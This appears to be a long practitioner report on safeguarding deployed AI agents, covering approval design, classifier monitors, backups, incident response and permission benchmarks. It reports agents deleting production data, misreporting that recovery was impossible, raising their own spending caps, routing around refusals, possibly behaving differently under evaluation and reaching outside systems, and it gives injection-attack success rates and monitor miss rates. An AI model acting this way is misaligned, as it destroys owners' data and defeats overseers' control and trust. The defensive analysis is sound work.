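TechRadar reports that banks are worried because it is unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. The law firm considers the question largely settled between banks and customers. It says that customers who hand over credentials are responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn the agent's authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. So a customer who stops using an agent should tell the bank as well as change the password.

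The harder dispute is whether the customer or the company that provides the agent should bear a loss. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear it when their software exceeds its instructions. According to Lukka, Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer at Amazon Pay, said the customer could be responsible if the mandate was vague, but the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent exceeded a clear mandate. Katie Haun, a venture capitalist and former federal prosecutor, told Newcomer's conference that courts would probably settle such questions case by case.

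Contracts may leave customers with little compensation even when the provider is at fault. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms from May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms from June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A shop that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under such a cap, even if the agent lost $50,000.

Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes will depend on which side can prove its version of events. The provider often holds the logs, so the customer may need evidence from the company it is claiming against. *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs and to records of what it was told to do. That access is much easier to negotiate before the agent's first payment than after a loss.

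## How to handle actions that cannot be undone

Even an agent with narrow permissions may have to do things that nobody can reverse, such as emailing a customer or paying a supplier. For each kind of action, the organisation can allow it, delay its effect so that someone has time to cancel, require a person's approval, or forbid it.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API and rated 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals a day if it asked only about irreversible actions. The share would presumably be much higher for an agent that mostly answers customers' mail.

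### Choosing between the four options

The rule should apply to a specific action on a specific target, because deleting a test volume and deleting a live one need different treatment. The organisation gathers the facts in the first two steps below, then takes the first remaining step that fits.

1. Work out how someone would undo the action, how long that would take and what would still be lost. If nobody has ever tried the method, treat the action as irreversible.
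2. Estimate the loss from one mistake, and from the same mistake repeated until somebody notices.
3. Forbid the action if the agent's work doesn't require it, or if the loss would be unacceptable even with an approver who sometimes gets it wrong.
4. Allow it if undoing it is cheap or the loss is small.
5. Delay it if somebody would probably notice a mistake before the delay ended.
6. Otherwise, require approval.

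The shop from the earlier examples might reach these decisions:

| Action | Way to undo it | Loss from one mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | None, since nobody can take back what the agent has read | Small for an order's status, large for a password | Allow the records the task needs and forbid the rest |
| Editing a draft | Restore the previous version | A few minutes' work | Allow |
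| Sending mail | None once it arrives | An awkward apology, or a leak of customer data | Delay ordinary replies by 15 minutes, and require approval for attachments and mailing lists |
| Paying an invoice | Ask the supplier to return the money | Up to the agent's payment limit | Allow small payments within the agent's limits and require approval for the rest |
| Deleting a production volume | Restore a backup, if a good one exists | The order history | Forbid |

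The 15-minute delay helps only if a staff member checks the outgoing mail. A delay would help less with invoices, because a bill for goods that never arrived looks just as plausible the next day. Someone has to compare the bill with the delivery records, and that person might as well approve it too.

The shop forbids the last action, deleting a production volume, by leaving that permission out of the agent's credential. A member of staff can delete one on the rare occasions when this is necessary. In staging, the shop could let the agent delete any volume that a script can rebuild.

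### What an approver needs to see

Approval means little unless the approver knows what the action will affect, which environment it is in, what will happen and how to reverse it. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by its ID, so a person who saw it could not have known that the volume was in production. A more useful request would look like this:

- **Target:** the volume "orders-db", which the shop's website wrote to two minutes ago
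- **Environment:** production
- **Effect:** deletes the live order history and the backups stored with it
- **Way back:** recoverable for 48 hours, after which the newest separate backup is 14 hours old

Software should get these facts from the hosting provider, not the agent, because the agent may be mistaken. The approval should cover only that exact request and work only once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, likewise recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

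An approver may also need to know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens, including one that links each request to the agent's previous actions. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier looks harmless unless the approver can see that the agent has just filled it with customers' addresses.

Many approval prompts show only the text of a command, which often isn't enough to judge it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project called a Makefile determines what the command deletes, so the same text can remove only the build files or erase the source code and its history.

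The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox without internet access and records what the command does. An AI approver reads a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the approver accepts them; otherwise, it restores the sandbox to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Each task also had a harmless version with the same command. The approver, a language model, blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it also stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two versions apart either.

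Caper can't take back anything that leaves the sandbox, and a malicious program might behave well until it detects that it is outside a sandbox. The approver has to see the actual message before an email is sent, and the payee and amount before a payment is made.

### Why approval becomes routine

People who use coding agents approve almost everything. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier was Anthropic's figure for Claude Code, which the company put at 97% in August 2026. Most of those commands were probably safe, so showing people a dangerous one is a better test of how carefully they check.

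Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful at work, where they have live data to lose. The decline is consistent with repetition making people less careful, but testers who got through many prompts may have been less careful from the start.

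Participants did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but those who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up still approved 96 of the 238 that overreached (40.3%). Having participants write their own permission rules in advance didn't help. In the first group of 94 participants, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing actions did.

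Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often, and about things that matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected some of those plans because they were bad, but they were at least reading them.

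### Anthropic's classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with an AI reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an action can take one of three routes:

1. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead because the user can review them through version control.
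3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which in the version described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and withholds the tools' results because they may contain injected instructions. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons step by step before making a final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or stops if no user is present.

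The quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent did something harmful that went beyond its user's request, the quick decision missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

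The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions in the sample (17%), but the sample is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method) runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. If an agent attempted 20 such actions a year, the classifier might miss two to six of them.

Even that range depends on the 52 cases being typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

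Results from other tests vary widely. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but these were chosen to be obvious. Tu and Tu cite an outside stress test in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions never went to the classifier. According to Wu and colleagues, that test used requests with ambiguous targets and scope, which are harder to judge. When they ran auto mode on tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% ended badly, compared with 71.6% without any approval. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this result is better evidence about judging commands by their text than about Anthropic's model.

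An organisation could use a stricter setting for irreversible actions. If the agent makes eight such calls a day and the quick decision wrongly blocks 8.5% of them, staff would handle about two false alarms every three days. Most organisations could accept that in exchange for fewer misses, though false alarms may be more common for these calls than for ordinary ones.

By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Anyone using Claude Code on live systems should therefore check which mode it starts in.

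### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

An approval step can also fail if the agent can approve its own request. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that most models in a test by Cornell Tech and Yale raised their own spending caps when they could reach the approval channel. Approval therefore needs to go through a channel the agent cannot reach with any credentials, open sessions or files it has. The permission audit should cover that channel too.

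The rules about what needs approval also belong where the agent can't change them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals and logs this way. An instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" can fail even if the model tries to follow it, because software often replaces the older messages in a long session with a summary that may leave the instruction out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which these summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average.

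A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of the agent's requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion gives people time to discover a mistake. The system marks the data as deleted and stops anyone using it, but erases it only after a set period.

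Railway's 48-hour recovery period originally covered only deletions made through its dashboard. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the recovery period now covered the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

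When a volume is deleted, Railway emails a link that an administrator can open to recover it, as its support bot explains in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, the bot told another customer that nobody can shorten the 48-hour wait. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to delete data immediately, but it also stops an agent from skipping the wait.

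A 48-hour delay may still be too short. If an agent deletes the shop's volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the warning email until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours have passed and the data is gone. The delay should be longer than the longest period in which nobody is watching, or the warning should go to someone who works weekends.

Delayed deletion doesn't cover every way of destroying data. If an agent empties a table or overwrites every price, it hasn't deleted the volume, so the recovery period never starts. The shop needs a backup to recover from those mistakes.

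### Backups and restore tests

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't destroy it. It should be in a separate account, and no credentials the agent holds or could find should allow it to delete the backup. A live replica isn't a substitute because it copies every change as it happens, including deletions.

The age of the newest usable backup determines how much data is lost:

data lost = rate of new data × age of the backup

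The shop takes 100 orders an hour. If an agent destroys the order history at 4 p.m., the loss depends on which backup survives:

| Newest usable backup | Age | Orders missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. today | 1 hour | 100 |
| 2 a.m. today | 14 hours | 1,400 |
| 2 a.m. yesterday, because last night's backup failed | 38 hours | 3,800 |
| A separate copy made 90 days ago | 2,160 hours | 216,000 |

If failures are equally likely at any time, the average failure loses half a backup interval's worth of data. At 100 orders an hour, that is 1,200 orders with daily backups and 50 with hourly ones.

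Frequent backups don't help if the shop keeps too few of them. Suppose an agent corrupts some orders on Monday and staff notice on Thursday. If the shop keeps only the last 24 hourly backups, they all contain the corrupted orders. It is safer to also keep some older copies, such as one for each day of the past month.

Nobody knows whether a backup works until they have restored it. For a restore test, someone other than the agent loads the newest backup onto a separate system, without using anything from the production account. They check the time of the latest order, compare the number of rows with the live database and try some ordinary tasks, such as looking up a customer. They also time the restore, because in a real failure the order system would be down until it finished. A failed test takes up an afternoon, whereas Grigorev discovered the weakness in his backups only after he had lost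 the course platform.

### The first hour after a failure

The shop should write its plan before anything goes wrong and keep a copy outside the systems the agent can reach. If a recovery period is running, one person should contact the hosting provider immediately while others follow these steps.

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** Closing the agent's window isn't enough, because other agents or scheduled jobs may still be using the same token. Staff should cancel each credential at the service that issued it, including any that the agent could have found, and end its logged-in sessions. The register from the permission audit tells them where to look. Revoking a shared credential may also stop something the shop needs, which is a good reason not to share them.

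2. **Preserve the logs.** Staff should copy the agent's transcript, its commands and the records kept by the hosting provider, database and bank to storage that the agent can't write to. They shouldn't wipe the agent's computer yet, since it may hold the only copy of some records. The agent's own log may have gaps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent logs that rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the other services' records may be needed to establish the order of events.

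3. **Establish the facts without relying on the agent's account.** Replit's agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible when it wasn't. Staff should check for themselves what is missing and which backups exist, then search the logs for everything else the credentials did. An agent that deleted one volume may also have changed settings or sent mail. Why the agent did it can wait. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods for finding the step that caused a failure succeeded in only 14.2% of cases.

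4. **Restore the data.** It is best to restore the backup beside the damaged system instead of over it, so that a bad backup doesn't destroy whatever survived. Once the restored copy passes the same checks as in a restore test, the shop can switch to it and fill the gap from payment records and confirmation emails. A large database may take much longer than an hour.

If the agent also sent payments or emails, the shop has to ask the bank to stop or recall the payments, and tell customers if their details have leaked.

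Before the agent returns to work, staff should check its saved notes and start a new session. If an injected instruction caused the failure, the agent may have saved that instruction in its memory and could follow it again in a later session. Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing messages from a conversation doesn't undo what the agent wrote elsewhere. The agent should get new credentials only after someone has removed the permission that made the damage possible.

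## How to test an agent in the environment where it will work

Before an agent starts work, or returns to it after a failure, the organisation needs to know how the agent behaves with the tools, data and permissions it will have. Developers publish safety scores for their models, but Surapani and colleagues argue that agent safety "cannot be reduced to model alignment".

### Why a model's safety score isn't enough

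Even if a model resists 99% of the injected instructions in a published test, the shop from the earlier examples can't tell from that result whether its payment service refunds a customer twice when a request times out, or whether the agent can open a file that holds an administrator's key. The test used other tools, data and permissions, and its tools may never have failed. The shop's remaining risk is deployment-specific, meaning it comes from the permissions, data and safeguards of its own installation.

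The program that runs the model also affects how well an agent performs. In *Permission Denied*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of a set of programming tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, but only 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. Those figures measure ability, but if switching programs can halve a model's success rate, it could easily affect the model's safety as well.

### Describing the job and copying the installation

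The permission audit has listed what the agent can reach. For each item, the assessment adds the worst credible loss, which is the most damage the agent could plausibly do if it behaved badly and only the limits outside the model restricted it. Suppose the shop wants an agent to answer 1,000 customer emails a day and issue refunds, with total refunds capped at $1,000 a day. The worst credible losses would include $1,000 a day in wrong refunds and the disclosure of customers' addresses to other customers.

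According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a mistake does more harm if the agent can read sensitive data, change things, reach outside systems or take irreversible actions. Mistakes are more likely if the agent makes its own plans, has a complicated task or reads material from strangers. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route by which untrusted text could move through the system. The shop's map would include customers' order notes as well as their emails.

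The shop then builds a copy with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, but with invented customers, a payment service in test mode and a mail system that delivers nothing. Staff should also plant a marked credential wherever the audit found a real key. A marked credential is a fake key that opens nothing but raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. Reading the key raises no alert, so staff should also search the agent's transcripts and outgoing messages for the key's text.

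The invented data should be as untidy as the real data. IMDA describes a test by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent checked the safety of chatbots. The agent handled prompts in different formats and languages well, but it relied on screenshots and had trouble reproducing long text accurately, which short, neat examples would have hidden.

The copy also needs to be cut off from live systems, including other people's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in July that models being tested for hacking ability at OpenAI had accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

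Before running the agent, staff should try the forbidden actions themselves. Boundary-Bench, the testing tool from *Permission Denied*, automates this. Before each run, it tries operations that should fail, tries to bypass the restrictions and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, it discards the attempt and starts again in a fresh environment.

### Running and scoring the tests

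The shop can start with normal tasks, such as last month's emails with the personal details replaced. IMDA recommends running the same tests several times, sometimes with small changes, because an agent may respond differently to the same request.

Next, staff make the tools fail on purpose. For example, they could make an order lookup time out, or have the payment service return an error after it has already paid. ToolPrivBench showed that agents often turn to more powerful tools after an error. The agent should usually check whether the action went through, retry if that is safe, and otherwise stop and tell someone.

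Finally, staff put hostile instructions in the places on the taint map. A similar attack worked on some agents in the Google test, where a malicious chatbot's reply sometimes led the agent to open an arbitrary web address. Staff should also test what happens when an ordinary user asks for something beyond their permissions. IMDA gives the example of City Developments Limited, a property company with an internal agent that answers questions about the business. Testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

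The test should pair each hostile email with a similar harmless one, such as a fraudulent request to change a delivery address and a genuine one. An agent that refuses both hasn't shown that it can recognise an attack.

Staff should score each run using records from the database, mail system and payment service, because the agent may wrongly report that it succeeded. A run counts as "excess access" if the agent finishes the job but uses access it didn't need. Here are some invented results for the shop.

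| Kind of task | Runs | Right outcome | Excess access | Wrong refusal | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300 | 282 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Broken tools | 100 | 71 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Hostile text | 100 | 86 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The overall rate of excess access is only 2% (10 of 500 runs), but it is 7% when tools break, so the risk would be much higher than average during an outage.

### Deciding, starting small and retesting

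The shop should choose its pass marks before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. If the agent fails, staff should find out which permissions it misused, remove any the work doesn't need, and run the tests again.

A company can give an agent more autonomy on some tasks than on others. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, assessed an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

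An agent that passes should still start with limited access. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, before other agencies got them. At first it allowed the agents only on low-risk systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools. The shop could begin by having the agent draft replies and propose refunds for staff to send. It could then let the agent issue refunds of up to $10 without review, and raise the limit if the agent does well.

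A test result applies only to the setup that staff tested. The shop should retest when it changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions, or when the agent's work changes. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a light check for a small edit to the instructions and a full review for a new model.

### GrantBox

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced GrantBox, a test that connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, email, files, code and other services. Many benchmarks instead use simplified tools that their developers wrote for the purpose. GrantBox runs the servers in an isolated container, which it can reset after an attack, and records the requests they send to outside services.

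Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. The model also gave each malicious request a plausible reason so that it would fit the context. The researchers paired every ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious requests, which made 500 cases for each model tested. They ran the cases in two modes, one in which the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous tool's result and one in which it wrote a complete plan first.

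| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Deepseek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The average across both modes was 84.8%. Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because they could compare the injected instruction with the plan. The models sometimes noticed that an action would cause irreversible damage and asked for confirmation, but attacks that destroyed data still succeeded at least 72% of the time in both modes.

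These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a company's agent. Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks to be persuasive and added no defences, so an agent with narrow permissions should do better. The 4,000 runs also reused the same 50 attacks, so they are weaker evidence than runs with 4,000 different attacks. The researchers don't explain how they judged whether an attack had succeeded. They also don't report how many ordinary requests the agents completed, so their results can't show whether safer agents were also less useful.

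GrantBox installs the tool servers automatically, but someone still has to supply the services behind them. The server for Alibaba's cloud, for example, needs real cloud infrastructure to manage, and a mail tool needs a mailbox full of believable messages to be useful in a test. Resetting the container presumably doesn't undo changes in an outside account. Zhang and colleagues plan to add simulated responses, which would save work but lose some realism. A single organisation has an easier job, because it only has to copy the tools its own agent uses.

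### Boundary-Bench

*Permission Denied*, a study from August 2026 by the company Accomplish AI, measured how much tight permissions get in the way of legitimate work. It used Boundary-Bench to run 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed commands. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels:

- no restrictions, with full administrator powers
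- no administrator powers
- no administrator powers, write access to only a few folders and network access to only 205 approved addresses, most of them for software development.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages.

Every agent's success rate fell and its cost rose at the strictest level. The fall in success ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, while the rise in cost ranged from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5. An organisation that compared only success rates would miss that the agent with the smallest fall in success also had the largest rise in cost.

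Some of the failures were unavoidable, because the strictest rules made seven tasks impossible. To identify these, the researchers first ran each task's official solution under the rules, and 50 still worked. They then wrote compliant solutions for another 32. Of the remaining seven, six required writing to a protected location and one required a file from a blocked website. The headline figures include all seven. Without them, the drop in success rate ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

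The researchers also found faults in the scoring. In one task, the agents had to build a database program, but the automatic check didn't look in the folder where they were allowed to put it. Correcting the check raised their measured success rate under the strictest rules from 0% to 80.6%. A company that tightens its permissions could make the same mistake and blame the agent for the failures.

Blocked agents rarely gave up. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 refusals.

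The researchers looked more closely at GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, with 100 restricted runs of each. It usually built a workaround, for example by compiling a tool from source code or using substitute data. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In a real company, an agent might get around a restriction by using a stronger credential it finds in an unrelated file, so testers should check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

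The extra failures were fairly predictable. The success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%) on tasks where the official solution still worked under the strictest rules, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution. An organisation can therefore run its existing scripts under the proposed restrictions before paying for agent tests. If a script breaks, the agent will probably struggle with that task too.

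Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions hinder an agent, not how well they protect anything. Even its strictest level doesn't stop the agent from reading files, so the agent could still find a password. The results come from one benchmark, with three attempts per task, so small differences between agents mean little.

### What 300 clean runs prove

In the shop's invented results, the agent used no excess access in 300 normal runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chance of a failure is *p* in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when

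*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. At 1,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean about ten failures daily. (A quick approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.)

| Independent runs with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows at 1,000 tasks a day |
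|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the shop tests 30 emails ten times each, and the agent always treats the same email the same way, the shop learns no more from the 300 runs than it would from 30, so the bound is 9.5%.

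Whether ten failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Ten unnecessary $5 vouchers cost $50, which the shop might accept. It couldn't accept even one deletion of the order history, and no practical number of tests would rule that out. For losses that large, withholding the permission is much better than relying on tests.

### Why test runs may not represent live work

The calculation applies only to tasks like those in the test. If the shop tests its agent in March, the test emails won't include the complaints about late presents that customers send in December. Live sessions may also be longer than test sessions, and an agent with a memory may carry a mistake or an injected instruction from one session to the next.

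A failure rate is especially misleading for hostile text. The worst result matters more than the average, because attackers choose what to send. If 3 of 100 hostile emails work, an attacker who discovers one of the three can keep sending it, and may succeed close to 100% of the time from then on.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation to get good results. Customer names like "Test User 1" would make a test easy to recognise. Realistic data should help, but nobody can be sure that it removes the problem.

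Some of an agent's requests may be answered by a different model from the one the organisation thinks it is using. In *Permission Denied*, Claude Fable 5's safety filters passed 29.9% of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers kept this arrangement because it was Anthropic's normal one. If a company's live requests trigger the filters more or less often than its test requests did, it will be running a different mix of models from the one it tested. Logs should therefore record which model answered each request.

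The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that minor changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluation methods, and that these methods only partly capture real conditions. They think these weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That may be too pessimistic for a narrow agent with a few tools, but it is a good reason to keep monitoring such an agent after it passes its tests.

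### What official and professional guidance recommends

Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies agree on much of this procedure but disagree about which tasks suit agents.

| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Those whose risks the organisation has assessed and limited | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
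| What to test | Whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy, calls tools correctly and copes with errors | Unusual situations, different levels of autonomy and the agent's ability to get past safeguards |
| Where to test | In conditions as close to production as is safe | In a sandbox before production |
| How to start | Limit the users, tools or systems at first | Increase access and autonomy in phases |
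| When to review | After changes to the model, tools, business or regulations, or unusual behaviour | Continuously, with less access after failures |

IMDA presents a case study of an agent that handles salary payments. Secure hardware withholds employees' personal data from the agent and blocks any action outside its authority. Read literally, the agencies' guidance would rule this agent out, because payroll is sensitive and not low-risk. It would probably rule out the shop's refund agent too. The agencies' rule is a sensible default for an organisation that can't test thoroughly. IMDA's approach is more useful to one that can, or that has already given an agent sensitive access.

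The agencies also recommend red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They refer readers to OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, for ideas about what to try. Its resources include a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. A list of common risks can help an organisation choose hostile tests, but it can't show which risks matter most in that organisation's own installation. IMDA mentions three common threats (memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise) and cites a longer OWASP catalogue.

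None of these documents is legally binding in itself. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, calls it a best-practice guide. The six agencies also phrase their advice as recommendations and state in a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. OWASP's list is professional guidance.

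Laws that govern an organisation's work, such as those on payments and personal data, still apply when an agent does it. A contract can also make voluntary guidance binding. For example, a shop that buys an agent could require the supplier to test it in a copy of the shop's systems, share the results and give notice before changing the model.
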